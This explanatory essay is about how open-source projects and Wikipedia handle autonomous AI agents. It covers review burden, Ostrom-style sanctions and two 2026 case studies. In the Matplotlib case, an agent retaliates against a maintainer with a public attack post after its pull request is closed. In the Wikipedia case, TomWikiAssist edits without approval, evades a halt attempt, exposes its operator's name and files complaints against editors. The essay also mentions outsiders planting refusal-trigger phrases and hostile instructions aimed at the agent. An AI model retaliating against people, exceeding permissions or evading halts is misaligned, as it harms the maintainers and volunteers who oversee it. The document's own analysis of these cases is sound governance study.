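# Governing AI agents that contribute to shared code repositories and other common resources

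## How shared projects work and what autonomous agents change

Anyone may read, copy and alter the code of open-source software. Much of the internet runs on this software, and volunteers maintain a good part of it in their spare time. Wikipedia's readers similarly write and correct its articles. Open-source projects and Wikipedia both accept work from strangers, so they need people to check it.

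Some of that work now comes from autonomous agents, which are language models run in software that lets them choose and carry out actions, such as submitting code, without a person approving each one. In 2026 one agent publicly attacked a maintainer (a person with authority to accept or refuse changes) of the plotting library Matplotlib after the project rejected its code, and Wikipedia's editors blocked another agent, TomWikiAssist. Such disputes raise the questions of whether a limited role that an agent has to earn can replace a ban, and what a penalty can achieve when the agent may have no lasting motives for the penalty to influence.

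An AI-assisted contribution is code that a person writes with AI help, submits and takes responsibility for. Many projects accept such contributions but refuse those from agents that act alone.

### How a change gets in

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a set of files and a record of their changes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts many of the best-known repositories. Work often starts with an issue, a public note in which someone describes a bug or asks for a feature. People discuss the issue, and someone offers to work on it.

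Outsiders usually cannot write to the repository. They open a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and then merges or closes. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the process. The contributor makes a separate branch or a complete copy (a fork) of the code, saves changes to it in units called commits, and asks the project to merge them into its main version. Reviewers see which lines differ and can comment on any of them, while automated checks run the project's tests. The contributor revises the change, sometimes over several rounds. Anyone with push access (permission to write to the repository) can merge it, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*.

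Maintainers check whether a change suits the project's design and conventions as well as whether it passes the tests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) notes from earlier research that acceptance also depends on the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project, and responsiveness during review. Through this process, contributors build up standing, which is the trust and permissions they have accumulated in a project. Projects need contributors to do this because they replace departing maintainers through the usual path from user to author of occasional patches to core developer, described in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

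Wikipedia's editors mostly check changes after publication, whereas maintainers review pull requests before merging them. Anyone can edit most pages, and the new text goes live on saving. The site keeps every earlier version, so another editor can quickly undo the change. Volunteers watch a feed of recent changes, keep lists of pages they care about, and discuss disagreements on each article's talk page. Administrators can restrict who edits a page or block an account, and edits by new accounts to some pages wait for approval. An ignored pull request leaves the code unchanged and lengthens the queue, but a bad edit that Wikipedia's editors miss remains visible to readers.

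### What an agent is made of

Maintainers who receive a pull request from an agent see an account name and some code. The system behind the account has several separate parts, and different people control them.

The model produces the text and the decisions. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains it, and the agent normally reaches it over the internet. The running software turns the model's output into actions. A well-known example is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, OpenClaw as of March 2026 used one long-running process to receive instructions, often through a messaging app, pass them to the model, and execute whichever tools the model selected. Users can add "skills" written by other people. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026)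 lists GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models OpenClaw can use, so an agent can keep its name, account and files even if its model is replaced with another company's.

Text files supply much of the rest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents them for OpenClaw. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and limits on behaviour, and HEARTBEAT.md a short checklist for periodic background check-ins, which let the agent act without a new request. MEMORY.md stores preferences, important decisions and lasting facts. The program adds that file to the model's input only in private sessions, so a lesson recorded there does not reach the model in a group chat. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) adds that OpenClaw keeps its memory on the local machine in readable form. Whoever runs the machine can read, rewrite or delete it. Some agents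 are stateless and carry no memory from one session to the next, so a maintainer's explanation in one session is lost by the next.

(Repositories use the name AGENTS.md for something else as well. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a study of 67 projects' rules on generative AI, found projects that publish such a file as instructions to any visiting agent. Its effect depends on whether the agent's software loads it and whether the model then complies.)

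The last two items are the account and the operator, the person or organisation that sets up an agent and keeps it running. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, require a human to create every account. They permit "machine accounts" for automated work if a person accepts the terms for the account, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the machine does. Every agent on GitHub should therefore have a responsible person, but a maintainer may have no idea who that is, because the terms make a real name optional for ordinary accounts. If the account is blocked, the operator still has the model, the instructions and the memory. The terms allow only one free machine account per person, which should make a replacement harder to get, but GitHub can enforce that limit only where it can tell that two accounts have the same owner.

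### Why review time runs out

To send a patch to an open-source project, a contributor used to have to join a mailing list, learn the project's habits, format the patch correctly and justify it. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programmes, argues in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) that this effort worked as a crude filter. Most people who got through had engaged with the project, though the filter did not guarantee quality and kept some good people out. A model can now generate a pull request in seconds, but reviewing one takes about as long as before.

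The work of reviewing contributions is easy to underestimate. The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and related projects, published an account of it from Kyverno, a project where a chat message reading "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes" alerted maintainers to the problem. For each pull request, somebody has to read and understand the change, judge whether it is correct and secure, consider who will maintain it in five years, and usually reply. Often a second person has to review it too.

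Even correct code can burden reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish correctness from "reviewability", which is whether a pull request comes with enough context, evidence and human engagement for a reviewer's time to be well spent. They surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience in 31 countries. Respondents did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a pull request. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who replies, and somebody who will own the change after the merge. These are self-reports, and people may behave differently when they have forty requests to review. Still, an agent can produce a description and tests without help, but its change will lack an owner if its operator is not paying attention.

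Suppose a project receives 50 pull requests a week, each takes 30 minutes to review, and one in ten is usable. The maintainers spend 25 hours reviewing and get five usable changes, or one for every five hours of review. That figure is the time per review divided by the usable share (0.5 ÷ 0.1), so it doesn't depend on the number of submissions. If submissions triple, it changes only if the extra hundred take more or less time to review or a different share of them is usable.

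| Illustration | Pull requests a week | Usable | Review hours | Hours per usable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Tripled, one in ten still usable | 150 | 15 | 75 | 5 |
| Tripled, one in fifty of the extra ones usable | 150 | 7 | 75 | 10.7 |
| Tripled, none of the extra ones usable | 150 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

Reviewing all 150 requests would take 75 hours a week, but the volunteers had only 25. If they still work 25 hours and choose requests at random, they review 50 a week. In the bottom row, they would then find fewer than two usable changes a week, down from five, even though people submit as many good ones as before. The other 100 requests join the backlog each week.

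The weakest assumption is that every change takes half an hour to review, since nobody spends that long on an obviously bad one. If usable changes take 30 minutes and the rest take five, the review time per usable change starts at 1.25 hours and rises to about 2.9 in the worst case. That is still more than double, but much more manageable. Maintainers do seem to sort submissions quickly. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated material. The median rejected one closed in about six hours with little discussion, and the work itself may have taken only two minutes of that time. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, and in 117 the only reason was that the submission looked AI-generated. Sorting this quickly will sometimes reject a real newcomer's work.

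Afroz and colleagues found that 294 widely used repositories received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than projected from the two preceding years. That is about 520 extra a week across all of them, or an average of fewer than two per repository. The share of pull requests that projects merged barely changed overall, but for people who contributed only once it was 18% below the projection, which is consistent with the problem lying in submissions from strangers. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports much larger growth, with merged pull requests more than tripling from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million in 2026. That figure counts accepted work across the whole site, so it is a poor measure of how much volunteers have to reject.

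The load also falls unevenly across projects, which averages don't show. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories and found only 76 with submissions marked by a word like "slop" in a title or label. Two projects accounted for 42% of these submissions. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then stayed near that level. It is a lower bound, because the search missed projects that don't mark submissions this way. Kyverno's twenty requests arrived within fifteen minutes and, at half an hour each, would take ten hours to review.

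None of these counts measures autonomous agents separately. Afroz and colleagues removed accounts with bot markers in their names, and their data stop at the end of 2025. In the other data set, only 14% of the submissions disclosed AI use at the outset, and maintainers could seldom tell whether a person had looked at the code in the rest before submitting it. The figures therefore support only a general claim about AI-made contributions that take little effort to produce. Agents reduce that effort further because a person no longer has to spend even a minute submitting each contribution.

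Better models will help with part of this, because a larger share of changes will be usable and reviewers will spend less time per usable change. The total hours of review will not fall, though, as long as a human has to check each change. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) makes this point about AI tools for both submitting and reviewing changes. Its example is the Linux kernel's security list, where different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. The bugs were real, but Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

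Reviewing a newcomer's clumsy first patch used to be worth an hour of a maintainer's time because the newcomer might learn from the review and come back. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who now feels "like we are doing free work for robots". With a stateless agent, that is close to literally true unless the operator writes the lesson down, because the agent won't remember the review.

### Ostrom's rules for a shared resource

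In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds animals until the pasture fails. Baltes and colleagues think AI contributions follow this pattern, with reviewers' time as the overused resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that this outcome is avoidable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined fishers, irrigators and alpine herders who had sustained a commons, a shared resource that its users govern, in some places for centuries, without dividing it into private property or handing it to the state. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

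The commons in a software project seems to be the things that can run out, rather than the code. *Governing a codebase as a commons*, a developer's blog post, names reviewers' time as the clearest example, along with the coherence of the design and the trust that people place in it. The post is answering the objection that software is a bad fit for the idea of a commons, because copying code takes nothing from anybody, whereas a fish that one person catches is gone.

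Ostrom drew eight design principles from the communities that lasted, and four of them apply directly to agents. One is clear boundaries, meaning that everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource. Baltes and colleagues recast this as a rule about what a submission must contain, such as an account of how the contributor tested it. They would apply the rule to everyone because nobody can verify who used AI. That is sensible for AI-assisted work, but autonomous agents bring back the question of who may take part.

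The communities also monitored use. According to the blog post, this takes almost no effort in software because the repository records every change and automated checks run constantly. The post's author, however, directs the agents in question. In a public project, changes are easy to count, but reviewers still have to spend hours judging their content, and Baltes and colleagues warn that generated tests can repeat the mistaken assumptions of the code they test.

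These communities used graduated sanctions, penalties that start mild and increase with the seriousness and repetition of the breach. Baltes and colleagues propose a version for software in which maintainers first return an incomplete contribution with a request for what is missing, and limit or revoke a contributor's rights only after repeated violations. Finally, the communities had quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts, which in a software project could mean a named maintainer who hears appeals. Appeals also take up maintainers' time, and an agent can write them as easily as it writes code.

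Under the other four principles, rules should suit local conditions, the people affected should help make them, outside authorities should respect the community's right to organise, and large systems should nest smaller groups inside bigger ones. Baltes and colleagues offer their translation as proposals and ask projects to measure the results before and after adopting it. The original cases also give reason for caution. Ostrom's irrigators farmed the same valley year after year beside neighbours who knew them, so a small fine served as a warning for the next season. An agent's account may not last long enough for such a warning to matter.

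### What a sanction is for

Projects can respond to a troublesome agent in roughly three ways. Exclusion means blocking or banning an account, an operator or all agents. Redirection steers a contributor to work that burdens the project less or helps it more, such as reproducing reported bugs instead of sending patches for them. A restorative role gives a sanctioned contributor a limited task, such as correcting its own faulty edits under supervision, through which it repairs harm and can regain permissions.

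People who argue about these measures often have different aims. Deterrence means preventing a breach by making whoever decides whether to commit it expect to be worse off for it. Containment means preventing or limiting harm by restricting what an account can do, whatever its user intends. Repair means fixing the damage, including damage to trust.

If an agent opens forty unwanted pull requests overnight, blocking its account stops it immediately, at least under that name, whether or not the agent has preferences. The block may also make an operator more careful if they spent months building up the account's standing, but an operator who created the account yesterday has little to lose. A stateless agent will not remember the block. Deterring the agent itself would require stable motives, meaning preferences that persist across sessions and prompts and respond to expected consequences.

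Blocking the agent leaves its forty requests in the queue. The maintainers could let the agent regain access by closing them and marking the duplicates, but someone would have to check its work, and that would take time from the same 25 hours.

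## Matplotlib: a rejected agent attacks a maintainer in public

Matplotlib is a Python charting library. Its trouble in February 2026 came from a single pull request, submitted by an agent that ran on OpenClaw. The agent used the account crabby-rathbun and signed its blog posts "MJ Rathbun". In *About MJ Rathbun*, it claimed expertise in several programming languages and an interest in fixing bugs in scientific software. Longterm Wiki, an AI safety reference site, counted 28 repositories under the account. All but two were copies of other people's projects, mostly in computational chemistry and scientific Python.

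### From pull request to apology

Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, had noticed that the library could run slightly faster if it replaced one function from NumPy, the main Python library for arrays of numbers. He wrote this up as issue 31130, with a proposed fix and timings. The issue had the label "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks for newcomers.

On Tuesday 10 February the agent opened pull request 31132 to make the change. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the first version used a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately because the old and new functions treat some array shapes differently. The agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

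The same post lists rules for when the swap is safe, and one is wrong. Under that rule, the old and new code are interchangeable when both arrays are two-dimensional. But given two 3×2 arrays, the old function returns a 3×4 array and the replacement returns a 2×6 array. Perhaps none of the nine replacements relied on that rule, but a reviewer would have had to check.

The agent claimed that the new code cut the time for one call by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds (millionths of a second). At that rate, a program has to make about 134,000 calls to save one second.

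Fuqua writes in *The Agentic Smack-Down* that the account's profile led to a website that identified the account as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib had set the issue aside for human newcomers.

The agent described what it did next in *Two Hours of War*, a log dated Wednesday 11 February (Rathbun, 2026). It reported searching GitHub for Shambaugh's earlier work and finding at least seven merged performance improvements, one with a 25% speed-up. It wrote a post that named him in the title and accused him of gatekeeping, published it on its own website and linked to it from the closed request. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the dispute that week, quoted the agent's comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." In the log, the agent listed the post and the link under "Counterattack" and blamed the closure on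 ego and insecurity. It included "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider an appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

Shambaugh and another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, answered at length on the pull request. Hoffmann explained the purpose of beginner issues and the burden of reviewing contributions. Shambaugh wrote that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request, and that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. He added that such an attack would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he preferred to wait and see how the situation developed. The agent then published another post, also dated 11 February, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The post opens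 with "I crossed a line" and calls the agent's earlier response personal and unfair.

By Thursday 12 February Shambaugh had published the first of four posts about the episode, and reporters covered it. On Friday the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing quotations attributed to him that he had never written, and it later admitted that AI had generated them. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's post.

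The operator came forward anonymously the following week. By 21 February, the agent's GitHub profile carried a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

### Why Matplotlib kept the issue for beginners

Shambaugh spent more time describing the problem, the fix and the timings in the issue than he would have needed to make the change himself. Matplotlib sets aside such issues so that newcomers can go through the whole process once, from reading the guidelines to answering a reviewer, on a task where mistakes do little harm. The project also runs a private chat room, described in its *Contributing guide*, where core developers help newcomers with their first few pull requests.

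Suppose, using invented figures, that a maintainer needs three hours to write up such an issue and coach a beginner through it, but only one to fix the problem alone. Each beginner then takes two extra hours of the maintainer's time. If one beginner in twenty stays and later does 40 hours of work, the project breaks even. If nobody who takes these issues ever stays, the project never recovers that time, however good the code is.

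If an agent came back with more code, a person would have to review that too. Matplotlib is short of reviewers, and a beginner who stays may eventually become one.

Reserving the issues for people solves only part of the problem. The Scientific Python forum post *What does it mean to be a project that is welcoming to newcomers?* recalls the work that went into guidelines, tutorials and mentoring. Newcomers could send a pull request with a lot missing, and maintainers would be excited to help them finish it. The post points out that AI tools can now produce similar ones. A beginner who pastes an issue into a chatbot and submits the answer is human, but may learn very little, and the maintainer still spends the three hours.

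### Whether only the code should count

The agent argued that open source exists to produce good code, and that its change sped up Matplotlib by a larger percentage than a change of Shambaugh's that the project had merged. It claimed that only the author differed, so refusing one change and accepting the other was prejudice.

The premise about the purpose of open source fails for this issue, which was like an exercise set by a teacher. The teacher doesn't need the answer, and a correct one from outside the class doesn't help. The comparison of percentages is also weak, because the time a speedup saves depends on how slow the code was and how often it runs, too.

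Shambaugh wrote that the maintainers would not have merged the change on its merits either. After further discussion, they had decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth the effort. A reader of his blog who signed as John objected that this contradicts the talk of helping beginners, since a human newcomer would also have done the work only to be rejected. John argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code on technical grounds.

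John has a point about the issue itself, which should not have been offered to beginners before anyone had decided whether the change was worth making. But the maintainers did not decide against it until after Shambaugh had closed the pull request, so he could not honestly have given that as his reason at the time. They also had to spend time discussing a saving of 7.45 microseconds to reach that decision. A project that judges code without regard to its author has to do this for every submission, including those that took no human effort.

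The agent's argument is stronger for ordinary issues, which aren't meant to train anyone. For those, Matplotlib relied on a general requirement that a human be involved in new code. Hoffmann's reason, which Fuqua quotes, was that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." Fuqua, who designs AI systems for the American bank Truist, adds that contributors implicitly promise to be available when a reviewer has a question or when the change causes a fault three releases later. Many people break that promise, so human authorship is only a rough proxy for what maintainers want, which is someone who will take responsibility for the code.

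The policy in force that February let people use AI. By Fuqua's account, it required a person to review the code before submitting it, which put the first check on the contributor instead of the maintainers. An AI-assisted contribution could meet that condition, but code that an agent submitted alone could not. The agent's apology links to a section of the contributing guide called "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage", so Matplotlib did not write the section in response to the attack. TCG's *An AI Agent Helped Got Rejected and Retaliated*, a company blog post about the aftermath, describes a rule along the same lines. Contributors must understand AI-assisted changes, be able to explain them, and make sure that the AI adds something of value. Shambaugh had told the agent that the policy would adapt as AI became more capable and reliable. (A feature in a magazine for actuaries, Actuarial Review's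 *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, attributes the human requirement to GitHub. It was Matplotlib's own, and GitHub's terms allow machine accounts.)

Matplotlib could apply its rule here because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent. Fuqua expects most agents not to be identified this way. If a project turns away only the agents that identify themselves, their operators have a reason to stop identifying them.

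### How far a person directed the attack

In his third post, Shambaugh published a record of the account's GitHub activity. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. Few people could keep that up for 59 hours, so software was very likely doing the posting, but a person could still have typed an instruction in the eighth hour. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, made much the same objection, arguing that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

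The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduced in his last post, describes very light supervision. The operator sent the agent messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile or seeing the post before it went up.

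In that denial, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the rest of the passage implies "did not". The copy in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has the same wording. The operator most likely left out "not". But the statement is the only direct evidence on whether someone ordered the attack, and it comes from an anonymous person with strong reason to play down their own part.

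The agent's instruction file, SOUL.md, may have led it to attack Shambaugh without an order from anyone. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh noted that OpenClaw's default version of the file includes instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking. He suggested that a model with those instructions, and a description of itself as a coding specialist, could treat a rejection as an attack on its identity and goals. The operator later shared the agent's own file. According to BestHub's *When No One Orders It*, a secondary account, it contained the phrase "scientific programming god" and a clause on free speech, but no command to harm anyone. An OpenClaw agent can edit this file while it runs, and BestHub reports that the operator could not confirm who had added the provocative lines. Shambaugh asked which lines were in the file at the start.

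Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same rejection to the same model with and without those lines, but they would first need to know which model wrote the post. The operator had the agent switch between several models from different companies, and deleted the virtual machine and rented server it used.

There is good evidence that software wrote and published the attack. The operator admits to letting the software post without review. The only evidence on whether anyone asked for the attack is the operator's own account. The instruction file plausibly influenced the attack, but this is a guess.

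Shambaugh thought that whether a person had ordered the attack mattered less than many people supposed, because either someone had found an easy and untraceable way to harass people or software had attacked a person who stood in its way. The distinction matters more for choosing a sanction. A penalty on the operator punishes the person who made the decision if the operator ordered the attack, but if nobody ordered it, the penalty can only encourage operators to supervise their agents more closely.

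### What the available responses achieved

Closing the pull request kept the code out of Matplotlib and took little of Shambaugh's time. The agent responded by publishing the attack on its own website, where Matplotlib's maintainers had no authority.

Locking a discussion on GitHub stops outsiders from adding to it. This helps when a dispute attracts a crowd, but it leaves the blog post online and doesn't stop the agent from acting elsewhere.

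Blocking the account would have kept it out of Matplotlib. Shambaugh chose not to ask for a block, and he probably gave up little protection by waiting, because the agent was submitting code to many other projects and could have continued. A block also would not have removed the post.

GitHub could do much more than Matplotlib. It hosted the account and the copied repositories, and the agent's log shows that it also hosted the blog, through its free GitHub Pages service. GitHub could have taken all of them offline with a single decision. The account was still sending code to other projects the following week, so GitHub had not suspended it by then. Even a suspension would have left the operator with the agent's instructions and memory. Complaining to the company behind the model would have been harder still because, as Shambaugh put it in a statement quoted by Slashdot, "No one company had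 the full picture of what this AI was doing."

Two people who commented on Shambaugh's third post reported that outsiders had tried to sabotage the agent by filling its pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. One of them also reported many attempts to slip the agent hostile instructions. The agent carried on. Shambaugh found that chatbots kept stopping when he asked them to research his case. He blamed their safety filters, but the commenters thought the planted phrase was the more likely cause, at least for Claude.

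The maintainers' long replies came before the apology and may have prompted it. They also made the reasons for the rule public. Shambaugh also spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account so that readers would find more than the agent's version. He thought this had worked for the time being, but that most other targets would be less prepared. He already understood how such agents operated and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists.

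The operator shut the agent down after more than a week of public attention. The statement that Shambaugh reproduced gives no sign of a penalty from Matplotlib or GitHub.

### What the apology shows

In its apology, the agent accepted that maintainers set limits because of "review burden, community goals, and trust", that a contributor who disagrees should ask for clarification, and that it had not upheld the project's code of conduct. Shambaugh had just made nearly all of these points in his reply on the pull request. He listed review burden, trust and community health among the project's goals, recommended asking for an explanation, and cited the code of conduct. A language model with such a reply in its input can easily restate it as an apology. So although the apology is good evidence that the model had processed the reply, it is weak evidence of any lasting change.

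The operator may also have influenced the apology. When the agent passed on the negative feedback, the operator replied "you should act more professional", and claims to have said nothing else about it. It isn't clear whether this reply came before the apology.

In its apology, the agent promised to de-escalate, apologise on the pull request, do better at reading projects' policies and keep its responses focused on the work. It did not offer to take down or correct its attack on Shambaugh, a step anyone could have verified in seconds.

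The following week, Shambaugh found the agent still blogging and trying to submit code across open-source projects. His third post reports no further attack on a maintainer. This is encouraging but proves little, because the agent is known to have attacked only one maintainer before it apologised and might have gone a week without attacking another even if nothing had changed.

The agent kept arguing. In a comment on its website's repository, it disputed that an operator is responsible for an agent's behaviour, and asked what an operator can do beyond adding a note to the agent's prompt. An operator can also require approval before anything goes out, revoke the agent's access to GitHub or switch it off, as this one eventually did. The agent mentioned guidance, given after the Matplotlib dispute, to "work out issues with maintainers" and to stop wasting tokens, the units of text that a model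 processes, on arguments. According to Shambaugh, the agent also claimed there that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. He found the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight. If the operator did give the guidance, any later improvement might have come entirely from that instruction rather than from the maintainers' explanations.

Someone could have checked part of the apology from public records by counting how many of the agent's pull requests before and after 11 February broke a project's written policy or took an issue reserved for beginners, and how many of its comments turned personal. Shambaugh released the activity data for download, which would have been a start. But the comparison would cover only a short period, and the operator could have changed the model or the instructions partway through without anyone noticing. Only the agent's private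 logs, if it kept any, would show whether it read a project's policy before starting work, and the operator deleted the machines it ran on.

The Ars Technica reporter also apologised that month, for the invented quotations. Shambaugh saw this as an example of accountability working. The reporter publicly accepted responsibility, Ars Technica withdrew the article, and readers who knew whom to blame left more than 1,300 comments under its statement. Those readers can check the reporter's next article for invented quotations, but the person who ran MJ Rathbun could start another agent under a different name, and the maintainers who received its code would not know that an earlier agent had promised to read their policies.

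## Wikipedia: approval before editing and the blocking of TomWikiAssist

Matplotlib required a person to review code before submitting it. Wikipedia has let programs edit without a person deciding on each change since 2002, when a program called rambot turned American census data into short articles about towns. Volunteers on the English-language edition call such programs bots and require a bot's operator to get permission before it starts work, but TomWikiAssist started without permission.

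### How a bot gets permission

The May 2024 text of Wikipedia's bot policy gives three reasons for holding bots to a high standard. They can edit far faster than people, their individual edits get less scrutiny, and a faulty one can cause severe disruption. The basic rule still applied in October 2026, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026): a bot may edit if its operator discloses it and the community approves. (The foundation is the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. It leaves the editorial rules to volunteers.)

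An operator opens a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" in its name, and identifies their own account on its user page. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do. They then file a request that states precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will assist it. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of technically skilled editors approved by the community, typically allows a short trial. The operator watches the trial and fixes any mistakes, and other editors can comment on the results. The group then approves the task, extends the trial or declines the request.

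An approved bot's account gets a "bot" flag, which relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from volunteers who watch recent changes, unless they choose to see them. Approval covers only the task in the request. The policy's example is a bot that archives old discussions for one group of editors. Its operator can change how old a discussion must be before it is archived without asking, but should probably file a new request before archiving another group's page. An editor who signs as Headbomb compares approval to a driving licence, which the group that grants it can revoke if the holder drives badly.

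If a bot has a minor fault, editors contact the operator. If the fault is serious, they first try the stop button that many bots have on their user page, and ask an administrator for a block if there isn't one or the matter is urgent. The approvals group can later attach new conditions, withdraw permission for a task or remove the flag. An administrator can block an unapproved bot without any of these steps. The policy recommends an indefinite "soft" block, which leaves the operator free to edit from another account.

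Wikipedia gave automated contributors privileges in stages long before language models could write articles. A bot goes through a trial, gains privileges for one task, and can lose permission for that task while keeping its other permissions. But the standing belongs to the operator, who needs a good record, answers messages from other editors and repairs any damage. Because the system doesn't depend on the program's motives, it is a promising model for agents whose motives nobody can check.

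The approval process is much less useful for an agent that writes. Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, including even spelling corrections, because a programmer can't foresee every case in which the "correction" would be wrong. One exception is for tasks where the community accepts a certain error rate, such as undoing vandalism. ClueBot NG has done this with a neural network since 2010, so bots that use machine learning can be approved. But an agent that picks its own subjects and writes about them has no precise task to declare, and its operator would struggle to estimate its error rate.

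### From first edits to a complaint against the editors

TomWikiAssist ran on OpenClaw, the same software as the Matplotlib agent, and used Anthropic's Claude model. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a company that uses AI for financial modelling. He told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent wrote new articles on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the long-term future, and on two topics in AI safety, and edited other articles.

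The fullest account is *TomWikiAssist*, from The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the encyclopedia. Volunteers who check new articles flagged the agent's work on 6 March 2026 because it read like AI-generated text. The newsletter's author considered the Long Bets article competent enough to pass a casual review but not an expert one. When an editor asked about the work, the agent replied that it was an AI. It also put a notice on its user page that included the sentence "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add."

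It is hard to see what that responsibility could mean in practice, because an agent can't correct anything once its operator switches it off. Wikipedia's bot policy makes the operator responsible for repairs, and editors can enforce this by threatening the operator's other editing privileges.

The agent also admitted that it had not applied for approval. Malwarebytes reports that it later said this was because the process was slow. An editor then posted a trigger text intended to halt the agent, and another blocked its account. According to ForkLog, the blocking editor was Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, and the block was for running an unregistered bot.

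Users blocked from Wikipedia can usually still edit their own talk page to appeal, and TomWikiAssist kept that right. Less than a week later, the blocking editor returned to ask what the agent's purpose was, in case it was still running. The agent answered at length the next day and included what it claimed was its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for, according to The Wikipedian. This put the editors in an awkward position, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and they could not tell whether the name was correct or whether any person had decided to publish it.

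A second attempt to halt the agent, unlike the first, failed. The agent then added a section to its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in the heading. It complained that an editor had been uncivil by calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot, and that the attempt to halt it was harassment. It also described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. The block kept it from filing the complaint on the noticeboard where editors hear such cases, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing it. It then lost the right to edit its talk page as well.

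The charge about the agent's operator was the weakest of these. The agent returned to it on its blog, writing that being asked whether its owner had told it to edit was "not a policy question" but "a question about agency". Under the bot policy, one of the first things an automated account's user page should make clear is who runs it. The operator could have answered without giving a real name, since the policy asks only for their Wikipedia account and many editors use pseudonyms. The complaint about the insult is stronger, because name-calling makes a discussion unpleasant for everyone reading it. But a volunteer has to read the whole exchange to judge any of these charges.

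After its talk page was closed, the agent posted elsewhere. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its complaint that editors had "interrogated" it about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its subjects. The Wikipedian points out that the post accepted the block as fair but left out the conduct complaint. The agent also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to warn other agents about the attempt to halt it. As in the Matplotlib case, the project could not control what the agent published on other sites.

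The editors' two restrictions contained the agent. The block stopped the articles but left a channel open for questions, and the second restriction closed that channel after the agent used it to start a new dispute. The agent had already lost access when it called the block fair. No source reports that it offered to check or correct its earlier edits. To restore its access under the bot policy, its operator had to file a request.

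### Where the accounts of the case differ

Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026), a report in a Greek newspaper, dates the creation of the account to late February. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) date its first edits to the first week of March. Both could be right if the account was created some days before its first edit. In a post of 12 March, the agent claimed that it had "been editing for weeks" when editors flagged it. That is hard to reconcile with a flag on 6 March, when the account was at most a week or two old.

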